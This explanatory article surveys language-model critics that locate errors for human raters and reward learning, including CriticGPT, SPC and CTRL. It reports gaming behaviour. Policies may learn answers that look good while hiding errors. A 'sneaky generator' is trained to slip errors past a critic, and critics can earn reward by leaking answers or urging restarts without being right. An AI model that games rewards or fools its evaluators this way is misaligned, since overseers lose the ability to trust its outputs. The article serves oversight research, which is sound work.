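# Language model critics that find and locate errors, for human raters and for reward learning

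## What an error-finding critic does

An error-finding critic is a language model that takes a task and an answer to it and reports specific errors in the answer. The answer may be a program, a summary, a translation or a mathematical proof, and in most studies another language model wrote it. Developers want critics mainly for training, because a model learns from judgments of its outputs and people who judge long outputs miss errors. Programmers also use critics to review new code automatically.

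### Why one score says little

The training method behind most of this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human judgments, typically by asking paid raters which of several answers to the same request is best, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish a model. They also reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a math problem.

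Human raters overlook errors in long answers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of bugs in a codebase and factual errors in a long essay. If raters systematically miss some kinds of error, a policy trained on their ratings can learn to write answers that look good but contain those errors.

The other problem, which remains even when the rater misses nothing, is that the reward model condenses a whole answer into one number. The training algorithm assigns that number to the last token (a word or piece of a word). *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a two-sentence answer to whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. One sentence wrongly states that water takes longer to boil there, and the other correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature.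 The whole answer gets a reward of −0.35, whereas scoring each sentence for factual accuracy gives the false one −0.5 and the true one +0.5. The single reward doesn't show which sentence to discourage. The training algorithm can work that out only by averaging over many answers, and longer answers require more averaging.

People can supply the missing detail by hand. Wu and colleagues had workers mark the faulty passages. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark passages they liked and disliked, then had the model rewrite the disliked ones one by one. Training on those edits worked better than training on ordinary A/B rankings. A critic automates the marking, which is slow by hand. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a worker took about six minutes either to compare four answers to a question or to mark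 up just one.

### What goes in and what comes out

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, defined the critic's task in a form that later work kept. The critic takes a question and an answer and writes a text that points out a flaw in the answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had the critic also locate the flaw. Their critic, CriticGPT, reviews code from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each critique consists of one or more comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer.

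Their main example concerns file access. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution converts the path to an absolute one and then makes this check:

`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):`

CriticGPT's comment on this line is that `startswith()` is an insecure way to check whether a file is within a directory, because users could bypass it with symbolic links or similarly named directories. The comment recommends `os.path.commonpath()` or a more robust method.

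The comment correctly locates and explains the error, but its recommended fix is incomplete. The path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` begins with the characters `/safedir`, so the function would open that file. The function would also accept a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) inside `/safedir` that leads outside it, because it checks only the link's own path. Using `commonpath()`, as the comment recommends, would block the first path but not the link, because `commonpath()` does not follow links either. The function would need to resolve links first, for instance with `os.path.realpath()`.

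Some errors are omissions, so a critic has no line to quote. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a story about a quiet, hard-working king ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", and a model's summary places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game setting. Other errors are spread over many parts of an answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a companion post to the CriticGPT paper, limits the CriticGPT work to errors that a critic can point out in one place.

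Current code-review models return their findings in a structured format. OpenAI's guide *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* specifies a title, an explanation, a confidence between 0 and 1, a priority from 0 to 3, a file path and a range of lines for each finding, plus a verdict on the whole code change. The list of findings may be empty, whereas the 2022 model of Saunders and colleagues wrote a critique even of a perfect answer, and a separate yes-or-no score estimated whether there was anything to criticize.

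### Two uses for the same findings

Developers can show the critique to a rater, who then judges the answer. This assumes, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, that confirming a bug somebody else has named is easier than finding it. In the file-access example, many programmers would read past the faulty line, but most would agree with the comment once they had seen it. McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which the reviewers could keep, delete, reword or add to. A person still makes the final judgment, and RLHF proceeds as before. Researchers count this among the methods of scalable oversight, which help people judge outputs they could not judge reliably alone. Its characteristic danger is over-reliance, where a rater accepts a critic's claim and judges worse than they would have unaided.

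A critic's findings can also serve as training labels without a human rater. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) does this for a policy trained to write text with a positive tone. In one example, a classifier scores the whole text at −2. A critic then picks out the positive and negative passages, and each token receives +1 in a positive passage or −1 in a negative one. These token rewards are added to the overall score with a weight the researchers choose. A reward given at many points in an answer is called a dense reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics by having a model flag the step where a solution goes wrong, so the training algorithm can treat a nearly right attempt differently from a hopeless one.

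A rater can delete a false alarm, meaning a report of an error that does not exist, though this takes some time. Without a rater, the false alarm becomes a penalty on correct text, which is a reason to use a more cautious critic in training. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built OpenAI's code reviewer, take the opposite view in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They accept over-sensitive checks during training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters most, but want few false alarms in front of people, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. Paid raters are less free than programmers to ignore a reviewer. They also warn that a policy may learn overly cautious or stylized habits if it optimizes too hard against such a check. Both views could be right for different amounts of over-sensitivity, and only training runs can test this.

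### Errors, places and scores

A critic can give an error's location as a sentence or as a span, which is a stretch of text within the output. Wu and colleagues record each span as a triple ⟨*c*, *b*, *e*⟩ of the error's category, first token and last token. Their workers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of a span, though they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. Scoring a critic on exact boundaries therefore demands more agreement than people reach with each other.

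A step is one unit of a chain of reasoning that a reader can judge right or wrong, such as a line of a worked solution. A step can be correct without being useful, since a solver can reason soundly along an approach that doesn't lead to the answer. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of mathematical solutions with human annotations, tests whether models can identify the erroneous steps. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* checks its flagged steps without human labels. The policy retries a failed solution from just before the flagged step and from just after it. Including the flagged step cut the success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%, while including a random step made no difference.

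Errors also differ in origin. An inserted error is one that somebody put into an answer on purpose, so that researchers know where it is and what is wrong, while a natural error is one that a model made by itself. In McAleese and colleagues' example of an inserted error, a small edit makes a function that created *n* empty lists create *n* references to a single list instead, so that a change to one changes them all. They used such bugs both to train and to test CriticGPT. Their natural bugs came from answers in which an earlier rater had noticed a clear problem, which makes them easier for people to spot than average. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe, but they were not the mistakes that ChatGPT tends to make. Neither set contains the errors a critic is meant to find, which are natural ones that nobody has noticed yet.

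Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports. Suppose a program contains five errors, and a critic makes four comments, of which three identify different real errors. Its precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and its recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with human critiques, writes it in a convenient form,

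F1 = 2*M* / (*a* + *h*),

where *M* is the number of matches, *a* the number of claims in the critique and *h* the number of items on the reference list. For the example this gives 6/9, or 0.67. Now let a more talkative critic make ten comments on the same program and identify four of the errors. Precision falls to 0.40, recall rises to 0.80, and F1 drops to 8/15, or 0.53. The second critic has the lower F1 and has found an error that the first one missed. A developer who fears missed errors more than wasted time may well prefer it.

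All these figures depend on the reference list. If a comment matches nothing on the list, it may be a false alarm, or the list may be incomplete. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), GitHub's test for code reviewers, draws its list of issues from several sources, which should help but cannot guarantee completeness. Another difficulty is nitpicks, which are comments that are true but too minor to be useful, for instance that a function's name is not very descriptive. They count in a critic's favor under precision unless the researchers exclude them.

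### The other "critic" in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has long had a different meaning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that many developers use for RLHF, is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value network that estimates after each token how much reward is still to come. A value network outputs a number without an explanation. It learns from the policy's own recent outputs, so its estimates shift as the policy changes. It can give a low estimate right after a faultless sentence if the policy usually goes wrong in the next one. An error-finding critic instead reports problems in what the answer already contains or lacks. Cao and colleagues use both a value function inside PPO and a separate language model critic that stays fixed throughout training.

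### From summaries to whole repositories

OpenAI's work began in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticize short summaries of stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, using critiques written by people as examples. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues turned to code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. CriticGPT saw one short answer at a time and no other files. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 can search a project's whole code repository and run the code to check for suspected errors. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that by December 2026 GitHub was offering a service in which eight agents review the same change and combine their findings.

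### Kinds of evidence

The most informative experiment would be to run RLHF twice, with and without a critic helping the raters, and compare the resulting policies. McAleese and colleagues describe this test but found it too expensive. They assumed instead that raters who catch more bugs produce better training data, though they note a reason to doubt this, which is that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. Most of the evidence on critics covers only one step at a time between helping raters and producing a better policy.

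| Method | What researchers do | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on known errors | Give a critic outputs with errors on record and count its hits | Does the critic find such errors, and in the right place? | Whether anybody judges or learns better as a result |
| Experiments with raters | Have people judge outputs with and without a critic | Do people judge better with its help? | Whether their ratings then produce a better policy |
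| Comparison with expert annotators | Set a critic's marks beside those of specialists | Does the critic mark what an expert would mark? | Who is right where they differ |
| Training runs | Train policies with and without rewards from a critic | Does the policy improve? | Whether the individual findings were correct |
| Scaling measurements | Repeat a test with larger models or more computation | Do critics keep up with the policies they review? | Whether the trend continues beyond the models in the test |
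| Observation in daily use | Record how programmers respond to comments | Do people act on the findings? | How many errors critic and programmer both missed |

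## Training a critic on bugs that people inserted

CriticGPT learned mainly from programs that people had deliberately added bugs to. OpenAI paid contractors, from the same pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, to hide a bug in a program and then rank several critiques of the program. Because they already knew the bug, the contractors could tell immediately whether a critique had found it, which ordinary raters often can't do with an unfamiliar program.

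### Hiding the bug

McAleese and colleagues call the first step tampering. A contractor receives a programming question with ChatGPT's answer and edits the code to insert a subtle bug. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. The researchers call this description the gold critique.

A new critic would learn little from a bug that every critic finds. Contractors could therefore run an existing critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Bugs that the critic usually catches can still pass this check. If the critic catches a given bug with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it misses the bug at least once in three with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that it catches half the time passes in 88% of cases, and one that it catches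 four times out of five passes in 49%.

The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule either, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and themselves to spot. They replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so much of the data targets the weaknesses of ChatGPT and much of it targets those of an early CriticGPT.

Contractors who insert bugs by hand could leave traces of the edit, such as broken formatting near the bug, and a critic could learn to spot these without understanding the error. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, which are models that read a program and predict whether someone has altered it. On a test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered programs, small discriminators did poorly and larger ones did steadily better. Obvious traces are therefore unlikely, since a small model could have learned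 to detect them. The results don't show whether the large discriminators recognized the bugs themselves or subtler signs of editing.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues worried that a model might be able to tell that an answer is bad but fail to point out the flaw, and they proposed measuring the gap between the two abilities. McAleese and colleagues also used their discriminators to study this gap, and found many cases where critics pointed out a flaw that the discriminator missed. In the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that training a discriminator was not a good enough way to extract what the model knows, and did not pursue the question further.

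### Ranking the critiques

The contractor who hid the bug next compares four critiques of the altered program, three by language models and the gold critique. For each one, the contractor answers these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain a false alarm?
- How concise is it?
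- How good is it overall, relative to the others?

McAleese and colleagues separated these questions because one critique might describe a serious bug correctly but add a false claim, while another makes two trivial points and no mistakes. They told contractors to give higher overall scores to critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. They compared scores only among critiques of the same program, since people rate more consistently within such a group than across tasks.

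Contractors did not see who had written each critique, though they could presumably recognize their own. They typically rated the gold critique higher than an independent rater did, but occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive than their own.

Dividing the published token totals by the averages gives a rough count of 13,000 programs. About 7,300 of them have one human-written critique and three model-written ones, which matches the format of the tampering task. The rest have four model-written critiques each and were probably unmodified answers, which the researchers also included. The researchers describe tampered code as the large majority of their training data, but by this count it would be a little more than half of the programs.

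### From rankings to a critic

The remaining steps follow the RLHF procedure used for ChatGPT, with critiques in place of answers. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, using all of their critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's rating data as they had the compute to include. They then used PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly, using only prompts that asked for a critique.

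The critic receives the question and the code, but not the gold critique. The reward model can also work without the gold critique, because the researchers use this model again after training to choose among sampled critiques of new programs. This search, called Force Sampling Beam Search, produces longer critiques. The CriticGPT results below include it unless labeled "without search".

CriticGPT and ChatGPT were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, or saved state, of a GPT-4 model. Both also received the same prompt for writing critiques. ChatGPT is therefore a natural baseline, although it had the advantage of more fine-tuning.

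### Why a known bug helps

The researchers list several problems with ranking critiques of ordinary answers instead of tampered ones. Raters may prefer a critique for its style, be unable to verify an obscure claim, or not notice an important problem that every critique missed. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe error, so ranking their critiques does little to measure the ability to find one. An existing collection of buggy programs would solve some of these problems, but its code would look less like ChatGPT's.

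Their measurements of agreement between raters fit this reasoning. Contractors agreed with each other far more on whether a critique included the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they chose the better of two critiques overall, they often disagreed on ordinary low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed significantly more on code that had an inserted bug and came with a description of it. But the inserted bugs were also more severe than natural ones, which may have made the better critique easier to recognize. The description probably helped, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

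More direct evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its effect. McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on inserted bugs, as one would expect, and also on natural bugs that people had found. The researchers suspect that disagreements among raters produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 did the judging in place of contractors, and the paper gives no figures for the gap. The researchers also limit the finding to their computing budget, so a larger collection of ordinary answers might have worked better. Still, the worse results on natural bugs suggest that training on inserted bugs helps a critic find other bugs too.

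Other researchers have since applied the idea outside programming. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions, includes expert-revised errors in answers to difficult science questions, an approach similar to the tampering in CriticGPT. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert methodological flaws into descriptions of machine learning experiments. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. They estimate that 86% of the resulting items are valid, based on a check by graduate students. Inserted errors therefore need to be checked, because an edit may not create a real error.

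### Results on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes for each critique. They could run the code and use reference manuals. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them.

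On a held-out set of inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. After looking through the human critiques, the researchers attributed the gap mainly to contractors making fewer comments, then to missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

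The test may have favored CriticGPT, because its training bugs and the test bugs came from the same pool of contractors working under the same instructions. This may explain part of its lead over ChatGPT, but it can't explain why ChatGPT, which had none of that training, also beat the people. The contractors had also looked for bugs that a language model would miss, which put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage.

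The human baseline is more open to question. McAleese and colleagues write that it is "surely possible" to find people who would outperform their models. Their contractors represent the workforce that supplies ratings for ChatGPT, so they are the right comparison for a tool meant to improve those ratings. But a result against them is weak evidence of how CriticGPT would compare with a specialist reviewing code in their own field.

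### Results on bugs that people had already found

The second test set consists of natural bugs that earlier raters had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT still did better than unaided contractors on these, but by a smaller margin.

For these bugs, the paper's abstract reports that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time, while OpenAI's post about the research reports that they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. Both are correct, because the two results in the paper's appendix happen to round to the same number.

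| Test set | Comparison | Raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted bugs | Models against contractors | more than 80% | not given with this figure |
| Human-detected bugs | CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Human-detected bugs | CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The intervals use a confidence level below the customary 95%. At 95%, they would be about twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67% against contractors and 57% to 69% against ChatGPT. Both would still be entirely above 50%, the rate expected if the critics were equally good.

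The Elo scale, which comes from chess and which the researchers use to summarize preferences, shows how much the lead shrinks. If two critics have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the estimated probability that a rater prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

A preference rate of 80% corresponds to a difference of about 241 points, and 62.8% to about 91.

The second set was easier for the contractors, who wrote comprehensive critiques more often there than on inserted bugs. The margin could therefore have shrunk because the contractors did better, because CriticGPT did worse on natural errors, or both.

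Raters' preferences also reflect more than the number of bugs found, because raters weighed accuracy and brevity too. OpenAI's post attributes CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and false alarms. CriticGPT was also more comprehensive than ChatGPT on both sets of bugs. However, it raised many more false alarms than contractors did, which is one reason to have people edit its critiques. Human-critic teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

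### Does the skill carry over to natural errors?

McAleese and colleagues call the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors a key issue with their method. Contractors have to think of the bugs they insert, and some kinds probably come to mind more easily than others. ChatGPT's errors have different causes, so a critic could become very good at finding inserted bugs but remain mediocre at finding natural errors.

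The researchers' best evidence against this worry is a comparison between CriticGPT and a version of ChatGPT they trained for the purpose. The production ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, which makes it hard to tell what the inserted bugs contributed. They therefore trained the comparison model on a subset of ChatGPT's ordinary data, for about as long as CriticGPT, and even chose the saved version that caught the most inserted bugs on a validation set. CriticGPT without search had both higher precision and higher recall than this model on human-detected bugs. Training on mostly inserted bugs thus made a better critic of natural errors than the same kind of training on ordinary ratings.

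But the transfer was incomplete. Relative to the production version of ChatGPT, CriticGPT without search did better on inserted bugs than on human-detected ones, where it could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers say it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, as the objection predicts. They also cite its smaller training budget and more cautious style. The gold critiques may have encouraged that caution, because they were short, averaging about 126 tokens compared with 310 for the accompanying model critiques, and contractors tended to overrate them. Adding search improved performance on both kinds of bugs.

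Human-detected bugs are also a lenient test of transfer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a rough measure of this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They traced real bugs in open-source projects back to the code changes that introduced them, then had review agents examine those changes. Within its top five comments, the best agent named 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much of the project a reviewer has to know, but a critic's score on errors that people caught in review probably overstates its score on errors that they missed.

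McAleese and colleagues did test CriticGPT on some errors of this harder kind. It found problems in answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. But on difficult competition problems, where a test suite determined which solutions were correct, an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers had needed many samples from ChatGPT to get convincing solutions, and each critique was a single sample. They suspect that this imbalance explains the failure, but did not test whether using more computation for the critiques would fix it.

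Older research on bug detectors shows that training on inserted bugs can transfer badly to real ones. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a classifier to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. They created the training bugs by replacing variables at random in correct Python functions. The classifier was nearly perfect on new bugs inserted the same way, but on real bugs from GitHub its precision was 7 percentage points lower and its recall 56 points lower.

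The researchers then added correct functions to the test until bugs were about as rare as in real software, and precision fell to 3%. Even an accurate detector can have low precision when bugs are rare. Suppose there are 2,000 correct functions for every faulty one, a ratio that He and colleagues cite from earlier research, and a detector finds 90% of the faulty functions while wrongly flagging 1% of the correct ones. It would raise about 22 false alarms for each bug it found, so its precision would be about 4%. ChatGPT's answers in 2024 surely contained errors more often than one function in 2,000. But both of CriticGPT's main test sets consist entirely of code with a known bug, so neither tests how it behaves on mostly correct code.

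CriticGPT started from a far more capable model than that classifier, and people chose its bugs carefully instead of swapping variables at random. He and colleagues also improved their detector by following the artificial bugs with a second phase of training on a few hundred real bugs among a great many correct functions. Leaving out either phase, or mixing the two together, gave worse detectors. McAleese and colleagues merged all their data into one training set and report no such second phase, which would be fairly easy to try with a critic.

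Training on artificial errors may not be enough, even when they look exactly like natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudokus step by step. They inserted wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each one with a sentence marking it as a mistake, then the correct step. They later gave the models unfinished solutions ending in an error and checked whether the next step marked it as a mistake.

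In multiplication, Google's Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the artificial errors but only 20% of the errors made by a twin model trained only on correct solutions. Yet the procedure for making artificial errors could reproduce 99% of the twin's errors, digit for digit. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the recognition rate fell from 94% to 8% on Sudoku, but only from 100% to 78% on multiplication. According to the researchers, the artificial errors lacked the right context. A model goes wrong at particular points, and a similar model presumably also judges a wrong step there to be correct.

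This should concern anyone training a critic, since CriticGPT and ChatGPT came from the same checkpoint and may share blind spots. But the models that showed this had only about a billion parameters and were correcting their own work on toy problems. They also learned by imitation, without any reward for finding an error. CriticGPT's results on human-detected bugs show that a large model trained with RLHF can do better, but they can't show how many of ChatGPT's natural errors both models miss.

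In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones. They told an AI coding agent either to insert a bug into a project or to add a new feature, and kept the results whenever an existing test failed. The deliberate bugs clustered in a few categories, such as faulty bookkeeping and unintended sharing of data, while the accidental ones were spread more evenly, as bugs in real projects are. McAleese and colleagues' example of an inserted bug, in which several lists turn out to be the same list, is a case of unintended sharing.

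Sonwane and colleagues then used the bugs to train models that repair code. After a first round of training on other data, a model solved 49.9% of the tasks in a standard test. More training on deliberate bugs left that figure unchanged, while the same amount on accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. This supports the objection only weakly, because the gain is small and repairing a bug is not the same as criticizing code. The instructions for inserting bugs had also suggested shared data as one option, which may account for some of the clustering. The accidental bugs were also atypical in that they came from changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate bugs and 1.2 for the real bugs in the standard test.

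Inserted bugs are not consistently easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports that fuzzers, programs that look for crashes by feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs, found inserted bugs faster than natural ones. In CriticGPT's test, the inserted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones. Which kind is harder depends on who inserts the bugs and who has to find them, so a score on inserted bugs alone does not set an upper or lower limit on performance with natural errors.

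### Short programs with one bug in one place

All of this work used short pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python, took the largest block of code and discarded the surrounding text. The average answer in their training data had fewer than 400 tokens, and 95% had about 660 or fewer. They gave CriticGPT no other files and did not investigate bugs spread over many lines.

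These restrictions are serious for code review, where an error may come from how a change interacts with the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues found that even the review agents of 2026 have more trouble with bugs that require such non-local reasoning. The agents also did much worse on a company's private code than on open-source projects, partly because more of the bugs in the private code could not be inferred from the change alone.

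OpenAI's assessment of CriticGPT changed. In June 2024 the company wrote that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its rating process. In December 2025 Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, wrote with colleagues that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" and was designed for simpler tasks. They were describing a tool for programmers rather than an aid for raters, and they credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods.

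Inserting bugs by hand has another limit, which longer programs would not remove. Contractors can insert only errors they understand, but a critic is meant to help people with errors they might not understand unaided. A critic trained on the first kind may generalize to the second, and the ranking of model critiques leaves room for it to find problems the contractor did not plant. But the known bug, which makes the rankings reliable, is always one a person could think of. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs instead, which they expect would produce errors more like those models make.

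## Training critics on machine-made errors and automatic checks

Researchers have tried three ways to train a critic without paying people to insert errors. They have used a model to insert the errors, rewarded the critic when its critique led to a better answer, and rewarded it for agreeing with critiques that people had already written. With each method, the critic can sometimes get the reward without having understood the error.

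### Errors inserted by a model

For simple tasks, a short program is enough to produce the errors. Wu and colleagues, who trained small models on multiplication and Sudoku, used one to generate wrong steps. When the program altered an addition, it added or dropped a carry half the time. Otherwise it changed one or two digits or added a small random number. Such rules are hard to write for errors in a proof or an essay, so a language model has to write those errors.

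In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step of a math solution as a wrong one. The other, the critic, reads the solution up to that step and writes a short critique with a verdict on the step.

The researchers used PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people labeled each step, to teach the generator what plausible errors look like. They took pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 chose one of five common error types and then wrote out how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. The generator learned to imitate these outputs.

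To confirm that an altered step was wrong, Chen and colleagues had the model that wrote the solution finish it several times each from the original step and the altered one. They kept the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reached the right answer and none from the altered step did.

This test is strict, but it measures whether a solver can recover after the step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is wrong. It would count a true statement as an error if the statement led the solver to fail, and it would miss a real mistake that the solver noticed and repaired.

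The critic gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Its training data also include correct steps, so it can't score well by calling every step wrong. The generator gets +1 only if its step derails the solver and the critic misses the error. Training raised the share of its steps that derailed the solver from 21.5% to 33.6%. When the researchers stopped penalizing harmless steps, the rate fell to 12.1%, presumably because errors that are hard to detect are often very minor.

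The difficulty of the errors mattered here too, as it had for McAleese and colleagues, who asked for bugs that a critic sometimes misses. After one round of play, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding those games to the training data lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same generator fooled the older critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those games instead raised accuracy to 77.7%.

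Before any play, the critic's average accuracy had been 70.8%. The skill did transfer to natural errors, which people had marked in these tests. The tests use equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. But on DeltaBench, which includes long chains of reasoning from models such as DeepSeek's R1, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5% only because the critic flagged fewer correct steps as wrong. The share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

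Even so, the transfer looks better than in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where recognition often dropped sharply on natural errors. SPC also learned from natural errors. Its critic first learned from about 21,800 critiques of human-labeled steps, and its generator learned from mistakes in the same collection.

*CORRECT* (2025) also starts from natural errors, here made by systems of several cooperating AI agents. People annotate the errors in a small set of failed runs. The method matches one of these error patterns to a successful run produced by GPT-5. GPT-5 then plans where to put the error and how to adapt it, and writes the faulty action. The researchers used this procedure to build a benchmark, but it could also supply training data.

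In SPC, various models write the correct steps and a single generator writes the wrong ones, so the critic could learn to recognize the generator's style. Using the same model for the original and the error addresses this risk. The gains of SPC's critic on natural errors show that it learned more than style. SPC's reward also depends only on the verdict, so a critique that objects to the wrong part of a faulty step still earns +1.

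### Rewards for critiques that lead to better answers

One way to check a critique is to test whether it helps. Sherburn, Saunders and Gray tried an early version of this with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model in *Bootstrapping models to critique chain-of-thought rationales for n-digit arithmetic problems*. Each worked addition contained one error. In their example, the working for 65 + 62 carries a 1 from the units column and arrives at 137, and the critique says that the carry on that line should be 0. The model wrote many critiques, and the researchers trained it on those that led to the correct answer and repeated the process. On one-digit problems, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer human-written examples than ordinary training.

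Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL on programming contest problems. CTRL writes an analysis of a program, suggestions for changing it and a verdict. The policy model then uses this critique to revise the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests for the problem and 0 if it doesn't.

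An untrained critic rarely earns this reward, so the researchers began with imitation. They ran each program, gave a model the test results as a hint and had it write a critique. They then trained the critic to produce such critiques without the hint. For reinforcement learning they tried PPO first, but its value network gave noisy estimates of how good a critique was. They switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network because it compares several critiques of the same program with each other:

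*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*.

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for critique *i*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose one critique out of four leads to a passing program. Then *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so the successful critique gets about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every numerator is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the group.

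On CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems, the policy solved 7.9% at the first attempt. Revising with critiques from the untrained model raised this to 8.4%, and revising with critiques from CTRL raised it to 11.8%. The untrained model's critiques also raised it to 11.8% when that model could see the test results, so training roughly made up for not seeing them. Much of CTRL's advantage over the critic trained only by imitation came from leading the policy to break fewer correct programs. This happened on 0.9% of problems with CTRL and 3.0% with the imitation-trained critic.

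But a passing revision doesn't prove that the critique was right. A critic can advise the policy to start over, and the new attempt may succeed even if the critique was wrong about the old one. CTRL's imitation data included this advice for programs that failed every test. Revisions guided by CTRL were also less similar to the original programs than revisions after self-critique, with average similarities of 0.31 and 0.48. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CTRL recommends major changes where needed. That is plausible, but a critic that habitually recommended starting over could produce the same result. The reward also doesn't account for problems the tests don't detect. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, 16.6% of CTRL-guided solutions ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts.

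A critic can also solve the problem itself and put the answer in the critique. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a comparison model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. Although instructed to stop at the first wrong step, the model frequently continued to the end and gave the correct answer. On a set of 500 math problems, its critiques raised the policy's accuracy from 74.0% to 80.0%, while critiques from the paper's own critic raised it to 77.2%, so a reward based only on revisions would have favored the model that leaked answers.

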